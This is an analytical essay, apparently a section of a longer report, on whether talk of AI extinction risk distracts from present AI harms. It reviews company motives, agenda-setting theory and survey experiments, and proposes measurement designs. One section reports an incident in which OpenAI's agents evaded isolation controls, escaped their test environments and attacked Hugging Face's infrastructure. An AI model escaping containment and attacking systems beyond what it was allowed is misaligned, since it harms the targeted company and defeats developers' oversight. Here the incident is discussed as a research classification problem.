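There is no good evidence that OpenAI promoted fear of extinction to divert attention from present harms. Altman expressed the fear long before it could have served that purpose, and when the company wanted weaker rules in Europe, it asked for them directly. The case that OpenAI suppresses the fear is somewhat stronger, because it fought SB 1047, Altman softened his language as the company grew, and its president paid for a campaign against the legislator who wrote a safety law. But this is evidence of hostility to binding rules. It would resemble the tobacco case only if OpenAI's leaders privately thought the danger much greater than they admit, and there is less to uncover because they have already admitted a great deal in public.

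Anthropic openly promotes concern about catastrophe, so the accusation of suppression fits it badly. The diversion claim doesn't fit well either, since Anthropic's money helped elect Rutinel. A more plausible suspicion is that it supports strict rules because it expects them to hurt its competitors more than itself. The public record is consistent with that, and also with a sincere wish for regulation. Only the company's internal discussion of SB 1047 and of the $40 million it gave Public First Action could distinguish between these motives.

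At **Google** the answer depends on the person. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, signed the extinction statement, while the parent company lobbied against SB 1047. People who have talked to Google's co-founder Larry Page say that in private he dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist", meaning unfairly biased towards humans. If their accounts are accurate, he took the possibility more seriously than the company's public statements suggest, but minded it less. Nothing else in this record comes as close to showing a private view darker than the public one, but the accounts are second-hand and Page no longer runs the company. A court that rejects "collective intent" couldn't combine Page's beliefs with a lobbyist's letter to conclude that Google had deceived anyone.

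**Meta** doesn't promote fear of extinction, so the only possible accusation is suppression. There is some evidence of a motive. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* says that in 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Meta later opposed SB 1047, and Nick Clegg spoke of a moral panic. This is what Seth Baum called politicised scepticism. But unlike the cigarette executives, Zuckerberg seems to have said the same thing in private as in public, so he was probably trying to win an argument he believed in.

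Musk's companies are a separate case. His private and public alarm about AI have matched for many years, and he supported SB 1047 when it would have applied to his own firm. He also founded xAI in the same month that he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which would have slowed the companies he was trying to catch. That is a reason to suspect he wanted to hold back his rivals, but this motive has no connection with present harms such as discrimination or deepfakes.

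The leaders of **Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia** mostly play down the risk of extinction, and hardly any of their companies' internal discussion of it is public, so there is nothing to compare their statements with. They may be sincere, and they may also know that keeping people calm about the risk helps sales.

### The documents that would settle it

The strongest evidence that companies promoted fear of extinction to divert attention would be a planning document from 2022 or 2023 that recommended talking about extinction to relieve pressure over bias, fraud or lost jobs. It would have to come from someone with the authority to act on it. Such evidence would most likely be in the companies' briefs for lobbyists on the AI Act or in their internal messages about whether executives should sign the May 2023 statement. If those messages instead showed communications staff urging an executive not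 to sign because the warning would frighten customers and invite regulation, they would count heavily against the claim.

Proving the suppression claim would require different documents, above all internal estimates of the danger that are much higher than anything the company has published. Drafts of safety reports would help if they showed managers removing researchers' warnings. Instructions to staff not to mention extinction would also help if they gave the reason, since a company may also restrict what employees say to protect trade secrets. The correspondence between OpenAI's executives and Leading the Future would show whether the company had any say in the campaign against Bores.

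Some of the AI companies' files may come out sooner than the tobacco files, which took decades to emerge. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that, after the midterms gave Democrats a majority in the House, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Congress is more likely to ask about hacking, jobs and data centres than about the motives behind a one-sentence statement from 2023. But the tobacco files contained far more than the smokers' lawyers had known to ask for, and the AI companies' files may too.

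## What would have to be measured to show that distraction occurs?

Even a complete set of company files would only show what executives intended, and a plan to divert attention could fail. Showing that distraction occurs therefore requires separate evidence that present harms receive less attention, money or action than they would have if people had talked less about extinction.

Showing that talk of AI extinction distracts from present harms requires comparing the actual world with a counterfactual, an imagined world that differs only in lacking that talk. In it, ChatGPT still exists, companies still sell AI, and police still arrest the wrong people because of bad face matches. Comparing 2021 with 2024 doesn't isolate the effect of extinction talk, because much else changed between those years.

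### A falling share and a rising total

Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in one year, 400 of them about present harms. The next year, after much talk about extinction, they publish 2,000, of which 500 are about present harms. A critic could cite the fall in the share of articles on present harms, from 40% to 25%, and someone who disagrees could cite the 100 additional articles. Both figures are correct, but showing distraction would require an estimate of how many articles on present harms would have appeared without the extinction coverage.

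If 600 articles on present harms would have appeared without extinction coverage, that coverage displaced 100 articles, even though the total went up. If 450 would have appeared, it added 50, even though present harms' share of coverage went down.

effect = observed number − expected number

500 − 600 = −100

500 − 450 = +50

The observed number is easy to get, so the argument is mainly about the expected one. Researchers can estimate it from newspapers that hardly covered extinction. Suppose those newspapers' articles on present harms rose from 200 to 300, or by 50%. Applying that growth to the 400 articles in the first group gives the expected 600. If they had risen only to 225, or by 12.5%, the expected number would be 450.

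This method assumes that, without extinction coverage, the two groups of newspapers would have followed the same trend. But newspapers that ignored extinction may also have ignored ChatGPT. In that case, their coverage of present harms would have grown less than the other group's would have anyway, and extinction coverage would look more helpful than it was.

Shares are misleading because the total isn't fixed. The fall from 40% to 25% would prove distraction only if the extra articles on extinction took space from other AI stories, and they might have taken it from sport or house prices. Egan, Konisky and Mullin (2022), in *Ascendant Public Opinion*, found a similar shift in American coverage of the environment, which concentrated more and more on climate change over three decades. The share given to other environmental topics must have shrunk, but this doesn't tell us whether reporters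 would have written more about polluted rivers if the planet had not been warming.

Egan and his colleagues were mainly interested in how a new concern can take over a broader issue in people's minds. This is a problem for polls about AI, because a person asked about "the risks of AI" in 2021 might have thought of hiring software, and the same person might think of extinction today. If she says she is more worried now, we can't tell which risk she has become more worried about. Pollsters would have to ask about each harm by name, in the same words each time.

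### The case that attention is limited

Richards and colleagues support their point about limited resources by claiming that people have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so public discussion tends to gather around a few subjects. If so, a prominent enough warning could redirect the attention even of people who don't believe it.

Richards and colleagues also say that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known risks, but that "The converse is not true." Finite attention can't explain that difference, because an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on extinction. They seem to mean that work on present harms would also reduce the risk of extinction. For example, people who learned to resist manipulation by today's chatbots would be harder for a future superintelligence to manipulate, while rules written for a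 superintelligence might do little for anyone now. That may be right, but counting headlines wouldn't test it, because it is a claim about how useful each kind of work is. They also grant that talk of rogue superintelligence does some good by drawing the attention of politicians and the public to AI safety.

Their argument resembles an older theory about the news. Zhu (1992) argued in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* that public attention is zero-sum, so one issue can gain only what others lose. An American network's evening news ran for about 22 minutes without advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* held about eight. Cable channels had added many hours of news, but viewers still had the same number of hours in the day. Even in surveys that set no limit, people named no more than four or five important issues on average.

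Jian-Hua Zhu tested the theory on three issues that worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. For each of 48 weeks, he counted the stories about these issues on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening news. He compared these counts with 16 polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem, and estimated the weeks between polls by drawing straight lines from one result to the next.

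His model treats a change in concern about an issue as the people it wins minus the people it loses. With a single rival issue it looks like this:

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

P is the share of people most concerned about the issue, and Q is the share most concerned about its rival. M is the amount of news about the issue, and N is the amount about the rival. All four are measured a week earlier. The letters b and c stand for how strongly news shifts concern in each direction. The model multiplies news by concern because a story about the deficit can only make it the top concern of people who are currently more worried about something else.

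Deficit news did draw people's concern away from the Gulf War around the government shutdown of October 1990, and war news drew it away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again when fighting looked imminent. But news about the deficit or the war also increased concern about the recession. Zhu thought this was because reporters covering the deficit and the war often speculated about damage to the economy. Recession news appeared to draw concern away from the other issues, but those estimates were not statistically significant.

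Zhu concluded that competition was the norm, since four of the six relationships fitted his theory. That count is generous, because two of the four are the recession estimates that could have been chance. Of the clear results, two showed competition and two showed the opposite. He acknowledged that his three issues accounted for only 40% of the poll answers, and that figures for the whole public can't show what any one person was thinking. The poll question also creates some of the competition. When people have to name the most important problem, one issue's share can rise only if another's falls, even if everyone has become more worried about both.

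Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, applied the idea to Gallup's polls on the same question from 1958 to 2020. They found that American issues mostly compete, and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over time. Intervening studies of social media had found both competition and cooperation, according to *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0*, a note from CCR, the research centre that Zhu now directs. In the Gallup data, issues involving material interests were more likely to compete, while issues involving less material values were more likely to cooperate. Present harms from AI include both sorts, since lost work is material and discrimination is less so. Extinction talk may reduce attention to one sort and increase attention to the other, in which case a study that combined them might find no effect.

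The recession result is probably the most relevant to AI. War news increased concern about the economy because reporters connected the two. An article about extinction may likewise increase concern about deepfakes and biased software if it mentions them, but may not if it mentions only killer robots. Researchers could check this by counting how many articles about extinction mention a present harm, and how many paragraphs discuss it.

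### The case that worries help each other

*Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu telling readers to recognise the harms AI was already causing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander answered with similar sentences that sound wrong. One, in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, is that we should worry about the police faking evidence instead of police brutality. Nobody says this, because anger about one kind of police abuse makes people more willing to hear about the other.

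Alexander borrows the distinction between complements and substitutes from economics. Two worries are complements if worrying more about one makes people worry more about the other, and substitutes if it makes them worry less. Most pairs of worries are neither. Congressional obstruction and new variants of COVID may compete for newspaper columns, but only in the way that vineyards and space programmes compete for workers. Acemoglu is right only if worries about near-term and long-term AI are substitutes, and Alexander jokes that they would be the only such pair in "the entire intellectual universe".

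People have made similar arguments about subjects other than AI. The tobacco industry's Clarence Little said much the same about cigarettes and other causes of cancer. Early in 2020, many commentators told people to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus. Effective altruists compare causes like this all the time. A trade-off can also be real even if people don't mention it. Alexander suggests that campaigners may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack each other's causes. He thinks it breaks down for long-term AI risk because the subject sounds silly enough that people see no harm in giving it up.

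The comparison with the police also assumes that both complaints are credible. Many critics think the extinction story is nonsense, and a nonsensical complaint can make a sound one less credible. A doctor publicising a drug's side effects would not welcome a rumour that the pills contain microchips, even though the rumour also makes people warier of the manufacturer. People who realise the rumour is false may stop believing the doctor too. To detect this effect, a researcher would have to survey people rather than count articles, asking whether they believe reports of present harms and whether they believe them less after hearing about extinction.

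Newspapers are a harder case for Alexander's side than the police example suggests. AI coverage can grow by taking space from unrelated subjects such as property, so stories about extinction need not replace stories about discrimination. But reporters usually cover assigned subjects. A technology reporter who spends the week on a story about extinction can't spend it on a faulty welfare algorithm, and the property correspondent can't easily take over. On the other hand, editors reassign reporters when a subject stays in the news, as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Extinction coverage might therefore displace other AI stories for a month but bring more reporters to AI within a year, so a study would have to look at both periods.

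### A contest over standing

Some people who worry about extinction suspect that the quarrel is more about who deserves respect than about scarce attention. If a government acts on extinction risk, it implicitly concedes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the danger for many years, was right and that Timnit Gebru was wrong. People may then listen to Yudkowsky more and Gebru less on other subjects, including discrimination. This would explain why the police comparison fails. Mostly the same people complain about police brutality and about faked evidence, so success with one complaint raises their standing when they make the other. By contrast, the best-known voices on extinction and on present harms are often opponents.

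This isn't a very fair account of critics' motives. Someone who believes that extinction warnings are false has a good reason to object to them whether or not they affect her reputation. But it could still describe how the harm comes about, and it is close to Meredith Whittaker's complaint about whose injuries count. To test it, a researcher could record which experts legislators call as witnesses and which ones reporters quote, then see whether measures on present harms lose support when legislators call fewer specialists in those harms.

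An experiment could separate the effect of standing from the effect of attention. Researchers would show all readers the same extinction warning, but attribute it to someone known for work on discrimination for some readers and to someone known for dismissing it for others. If only attention matters, the warning should have much the same effect on concern about discrimination in both groups, but if standing matters, it should reduce that concern more in the second group.

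### Worry is not a budget

People can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a legislative committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money for grants. Zhu allowed for this by describing a series of agendas, from interest groups to news organisations to the public to policymakers, with less room at each stage. Evidence about one stage therefore can't settle what happens at another. Even if surveys found that extinction warnings left concern about discrimination unchanged, a committee might still drop a discrimination bill to make time for a bill on catastrophes.

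The clearest examples of trade-offs between budgets come from climate policy. In 2025 Bill Gates cut back his climate organisation, Breakthrough Energy, apparently in part to replace some of the foreign aid that the Trump administration had cancelled. The Breakthrough Institute, a separate think tank, lost a grant for its work on farming. Its *Of Course Prioritizing Climate Change Means Deprioritizing Other Things* calls Gates's decision zero-sum but defends it. It also cites an analysis by the charity CARE International, which found that rich countries had taken most of their public climate finance directly from development aid budgets.

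These are good examples because we can trace the money from one budget to another. The same article's example of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is weaker. The act funded clean energy generously and left out the child tax credit, which many Democrats wanted. This shows displacement only if Congress would have passed the tax credit in a bill with less climate spending, and it might not have.

For AI, Alexander argues that such a transfer is unlikely. The money for work on extinction came from people like Elon Musk and from bodies such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk. He expects that if the fund gave up on AI, it would turn to nuclear war or pandemics, not to algorithmic bias. A researcher could check this prediction against what donors funded before they took up AI and what they cut when their AI grants grew. The prediction covers only donors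 whose starting concern is extinction. A university with one post to fill in AI and society, or a government institute with a fixed budget for AI research, could have chosen either extinction or present harms.

### Tests at each level

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the main obstacle to nearly all of these studies. It came six months before the one-sentence statement on extinction, and it increased news coverage of AI, investment, student interest and the number of people using AI to commit fraud. It also frightened people, and Richards and colleagues themselves trace the "frenzy of concern" about extinction to the release of ChatGPT and similar systems. ChatGPT could therefore have caused both extinction talk and coverage of present harms to rise in 2023, even if extinction talk kept coverage of present harms from rising further. A researcher who found that both rose could not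 conclude from this that they are complements.

To deal with this, the researcher could adjust for something that extinction talk probably doesn't affect much, such as the number of people using chatbots. Adjusting for the total amount of AI coverage would be worse. If extinction talk helped to increase that total, the adjustment would remove the benefit the researcher is looking for and bias the result towards distraction. Another option is to look only at the weeks around 30 May 2023, when the statement came out and ChatGPT was no longer new. But the statement was not the only thing that changed around then, since Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google a few weeks earlier and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act.

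The table gives one test for each level at which distraction might happen. Researchers have already run the kind of experiment described in the first row.

| Level | What to measure | Comparison | Main confounder | Result for distraction | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Worry about each present harm, asked by name | People randomly assigned to read extinction warnings or something else | A single reading differs from months of news | Worry about present harms falls | It stays the same or rises |
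| News | Number, length and placement of articles on present harms | Outlets that covered the 2023 statement heavily or lightly, before and after | ChatGPT, which may have affected the outlets differently | Coverage of present harms grows more slowly in the first group | It grows as fast or faster |
| Legislation | Hearings, votes and laws on present harms | Similar legislatures with and without a major bill on catastrophic risk | ChatGPT, which prompted AI bills of every kind, and changes of party control | Bills on present harms stall when the catastrophe bill takes up committee time | They move as quickly, or pass in the same package |
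| Funding | Grants for work on present harms, by funder | Funders that took up extinction risk and similar ones that didn't | ChatGPT, which attracted new money to all AI topics | A funder cuts grants on present harms to pay for extinction work | The money comes from new donors or unrelated budgets |
| Research careers | Subjects that young researchers work on five years later | Applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed an extinction-risk fellowship | ChatGPT changed the jobs available to both groups | Those who missed out are likelier to work on present harms | They leave AI or work on extinction anyway |
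| Enforcement | Investigations and penalties for present harms, and staff time spent on them | Regulators that gained duties on catastrophic risk and those that didn't | Changes in budgets and in the number of complaints | Cases per complaint fall after the new duties arrive | They hold steady or rise |

The career test comes closest to an experiment. It would compare applicants just above the cut-off for a fellowship on extinction risk with those just below it. These two groups should be fairly similar, so the fellowship itself would explain most of the difference in what they do later. Comparing fellows with everyone else would be useless, because people who apply already care about the subject. The test would still miss anyone whom the general excitement about extinction drew away from present harms before they applied for anything.

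Limits on staff time may matter most in enforcement. An inspector who spends a week checking a company's plans for catastrophes can't spend that week on complaints about a lender's software. But new duties sometimes come with new staff, who may also help with older work. Counting penalties alone could mislead, because a regulator might bring fewer cases once companies start obeying the law.

A finding of "no change" counts against distraction only if the study could have detected a change large enough to matter. In the newspaper example, extinction coverage displaced 100 articles if the expected number was 600. A study that could detect only differences of 150 or more would probably miss this. The researchers might then correctly report that they found no evidence of distraction, and readers might take this as evidence that there was none.

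Distraction may also occur at one level but not at another. Extinction talk could make the public more worried about every kind of AI harm while a few large funders move their money towards extinction risk. Asking whether distraction occurs in general would then be misleading, and it would be more useful to say where it occurs and how much harm it does.

### Which category does a break-in belong to?

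All of these tests require someone to sort articles, bills and grants into those about present harms and those about extinction. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why this is hard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

The attack was both a present harm to Hugging Face and, for people who worry about extinction, evidence that developers can lose control of their systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and apologised for the disruption. The company's staff had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by an AI policy think tank, calls it the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's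 intentions, chose a target and carried out an attack from start to finish.

People also disagreed about what kind of failure it was. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that OpenAI considered it as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued something other than what their developers intended) as of security. The security company Recorded Future titled its analysis *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A reporter who relied on the think tank would write about loss of control, while one who relied on Axios might write about a careless company.

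Even counting the break-in is difficult. The AI Incident Database treats it as one incident, number 1604, with 12 reports. It appears at least five times in the OECD's incident monitor, where software writes much of the text. The entry for 20 July, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), describes harm to property and doesn't mention OpenAI, but the next day's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), does. A later entry has the headline *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), after the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Another, from August, is about agents coordinating cyberattacks.

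Removing the duplicates by date wouldn't work either, because the "Skynet Day" entry puts the attack on 22 July, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) correctly gives 11 to 13 July. A researcher who counted entries without reading them would mistake one attack for several, and could classify some entries as damage to property and others as signs of a machine uprising.

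The choice of category can reverse a result. In the newspaper example, suppose that 100 of the 500 articles on present harms are about break-ins like this one. Suppose also that the researcher expected 450 articles, a number that includes none about break-ins because it was projected from years before any had happened. If break-ins count as present harms, coverage is 50 articles above the expected number. If they count as extinction stories, 400 articles on present harms remain, and coverage is 50 below it.

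Part of the solution is to write down the sorting rule before looking at the results, and to have a second person sort a sample independently, as Supran and Oreskes did with ExxonMobil's documents. Events that belong to both subjects should have their own category, so that readers can see the result with and without them. Laws that address both subjects should be handled the same way. For example, a law requiring companies to keep their test systems securely cut off from the internet would protect firms like Hugging Face now and might also make it harder for a more dangerous system to escape later, so it should not be counted as a gain for one subject at the expense of the other.

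## What have experiments on public concern found?

The release of ChatGPT complicates most tests of distraction, but a randomised experiment can avoid this problem. If researchers randomly choose who reads about extinction and who doesn't, both groups will have lived through the same years of news. Any difference between their answers, beyond what chance would produce, should come from what they read.

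In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. One of the experiments gave a result that is awkward for this conclusion. The published results also cover only opinions, not what people pay attention to or vote for.

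### Five headlines and a questionnaire

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3). They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

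Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated capability (how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it). Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be). They used all three in Study 3.

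Participants in Study 3 thought AI was less capable of causing catastrophes than of causing present harms, and that catastrophes were less likely. They rated the impact of the two about the same. This is odd if the catastrophes include the end of humanity, and it suggests that people don't use a ten-point scale to compare the sizes of disasters.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Ratings rose by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in Study 3, though the evidence for that rise was weaker. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

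| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change in points | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
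| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, meaning they filed them publicly before collecting the data. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no headline had any effect. The adjusted P corrects for this by making the 0.05 threshold harder to meet.

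Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the one in Study 1 survives the adjustment. The experiments therefore give little sign that extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms, and only a weak sign that they increase it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post about the experiments, overstates this evidence when it claims that the headlines seem clearly to increase that concern.

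### The fall in Study 2

The awkward result is the 0.42-point drop in the rated impact of present harms. Its adjusted P of 0.051 just misses the usual cut-off, but that is hardly weaker evidence than a P of 0.049. Supporters of the distraction charge would also expect a fall on this measure more than on any other. Nicolas Kayser-Bril argued that talk of future risks makes current ones look small in comparison, and people who had just read about the end of humanity might well rate biased software as less significant.

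In Study 3, Hoes and Gilardi asked about impact again and found a rise of 0.11 (P = 0.45). How much this counts against distraction depends on which effects the result rules out. The article gives no standard errors, which measure how far an estimate tends to stray by chance, but readers can work out an approximate one from the P value. A P of 0.45 means the estimate is about 0.755 standard errors from zero, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

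standard error ≈ 0.11 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 0.146

interval ≈ 0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.146) ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

Study 3 therefore rules out, at the usual level of confidence, a fall of more than about 0.18 points, which is 2% of the distance from 1 to 10. The same calculation gives ranges of −0.18 to +0.32 for likelihood and −0.11 to +0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale. The headlines raised the capability rating for catastrophe by 0.31 on a scale of the same length, so Study 3 is consistent with a loss of concern about present harms up to about 60% as large as that gain.

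The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 lies well outside that range. The two impact estimates are 0.53 points apart, about two and a half standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide in only about one in a hundred pairs of experiments. Such gaps are more common when someone picks the oddest pair from a table, so this one doesn't prove that the studies differ. A simple average of the two estimates is about −0.15, with an interval of roughly −0.36 to +0.05, which is compatible with no effect on impact or a modest fall. The article's title is therefore more definite than this part of its evidence.

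The difference could have several causes. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. People in Study 2 each rated one randomly chosen present harm, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Everyone in Study 3, including the control group, also rated a full list of catastrophes. Reading that list may have had some of the same effect as reading the headlines, so the comparison with the control group may understate the headlines' effect. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and Hoes and Gilardi designed it partly to check Study 2, but another experiment on impact alone would be worth running.

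### What a single reading can't show

Participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight away. Someone who reads about extinction every week for three years might end up with different views, or might stop noticing. Longer exposure can do more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on existential risk from AI, where the event included a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The estimates of people who already knew the subject moved less, so repeated exposure may have a diminishing effect.

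The people at Harvard had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group of similar people who heard a talk on another subject. The changes listed in the survey's conclusion also all concern existential risk. But an event like this, with questions about deepfakes and job losses before and after, would be a tougher test of the distraction claim than five headlines.

The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group mixes the effect of reading about extinction with the effect of reading about AI at all. Outside the experiment, a person who clicks on a story about extinction might otherwise have read one about a faulty welfare algorithm. Researchers could imitate that situation by comparing the extinction group with the group that read about present harms.

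Some critics, such as Joy Buolamwini, object to people calling hypothetical harms more important than existing ones, but a headline that AI might destroy humanity doesn't rank the two. No participant in these experiments read an expert saying that bias was a minor problem next to extinction, and such a statement might do more to reduce concern. Rewriting every headline in the same newspaper style made the comparison cleaner, but also removed the differences in tone and prominence that might make real extinction stories more distracting.

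Hoes wrote on social media that people "consistently prioritize current threats" over "sci-fi doom". The ratings don't quite show this, because participants could give every danger a ten. The LessWrong post points out that people who think extinction is less likely than job losses aren't necessarily less concerned about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi also measured some things closer to priorities, including how participants ranked the risks, whether they would sign a petition, and which AI policies they supported. Those results would be more useful here than the ratings, but the article itself doesn't report them.

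The participants were also members of the public, so the experiments can't show whether extinction talk changes what editors print or which bills legislators hear. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risk was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

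Nobody seems to have published a replication or a reanalysis, although Hoes and Gilardi put their data and code online. The most notable response came from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. He called the study a good opportunity to admit that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He distinguished distraction in individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for laws. He didn't think the second kind had happened either, but he based this on political history, not the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators'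 attention.

A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that the finding covers only the effect of extinction talk on concern about present harms. Talk of present harms might still reduce concern about extinction, which is roughly what Max Tegmark accuses the companies of exploiting. One of the groups read only about present harms, so the data could be used to test this, but the article gives no estimate of the effect.

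### Which messages make people act?

Talk of extinction has to be fairly gripping to draw people away from other subjects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, October 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Extinction was not very gripping by this measure.

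The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk had the lowest average. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

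Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier research had also put existential risk last. The other two work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The four believe the risk of extinction is real, and they wanted a way to get the public to demand rules that would reduce it. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* summarises the plan as building "policy demand" around everyday concerns. For instance, public anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could later help against catastrophes. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

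So people who fear extinction were advising others who fear it to campaign on present harms. This is nearly the opposite of the diversion that Timnit Gebru described, though she might reasonably dislike seeing present harms used to serve another cause. The advice also suited organisations that design campaigns, since they have some interest in finding that the existing campaign doesn't work. But they had little reason to want a weak result for extinction, the risk they cared about most.

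The test doesn't show whether extinction talk distracts. It made people choose between messages, so the themes had to compete, as issues do in polls about the country's most important problem. To detect distraction, Trippenbach and colleagues would have had to show some people an extinction message first and then see whether the message about jobs moved them less. They also measured what people expected to do rather than what they did, and three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction. The test came before the events of 2026 that drew attention to the subject, so extinction might score better now.

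Measured concern about AI depends heavily on the form of the question. Trippenbach and colleagues note that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The two figures are close, though the questions were worded differently. When people had to choose, jobs came first and existential risk last. Someone may be quite worried about both dangers but willing to write to a politician about only one.

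### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers have studied the same question for longer. In 1997 the psychologist Elke Weber suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about the environment falls when other worries become more pressing. After the 2008 recession, Weber and the psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh separately found that concern about climate change had declined. Some people expressed this as doubt that the problem was real or serious.

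The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 people in Britain in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. They could therefore see whether individuals had changed their minds, whereas two smaller surveys that year had compared different people.

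Concern about climate change hardly changed. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer didn't change by a statistically significant amount. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% said climate change and 33% said COVID-19.

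The topics people discussed changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. This suggests that people paid less attention to climate while their beliefs about it stayed much the same, though the fall in share doesn't measure the change in the number of climate tweets.

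Hoes and Gilardi's Zurich experiments measured beliefs, so they would not detect a shift in attention. If extinction talk draws attention away from present harms, as the pandemic did from climate change, people could read and talk less about biased software while still rating it a serious problem.

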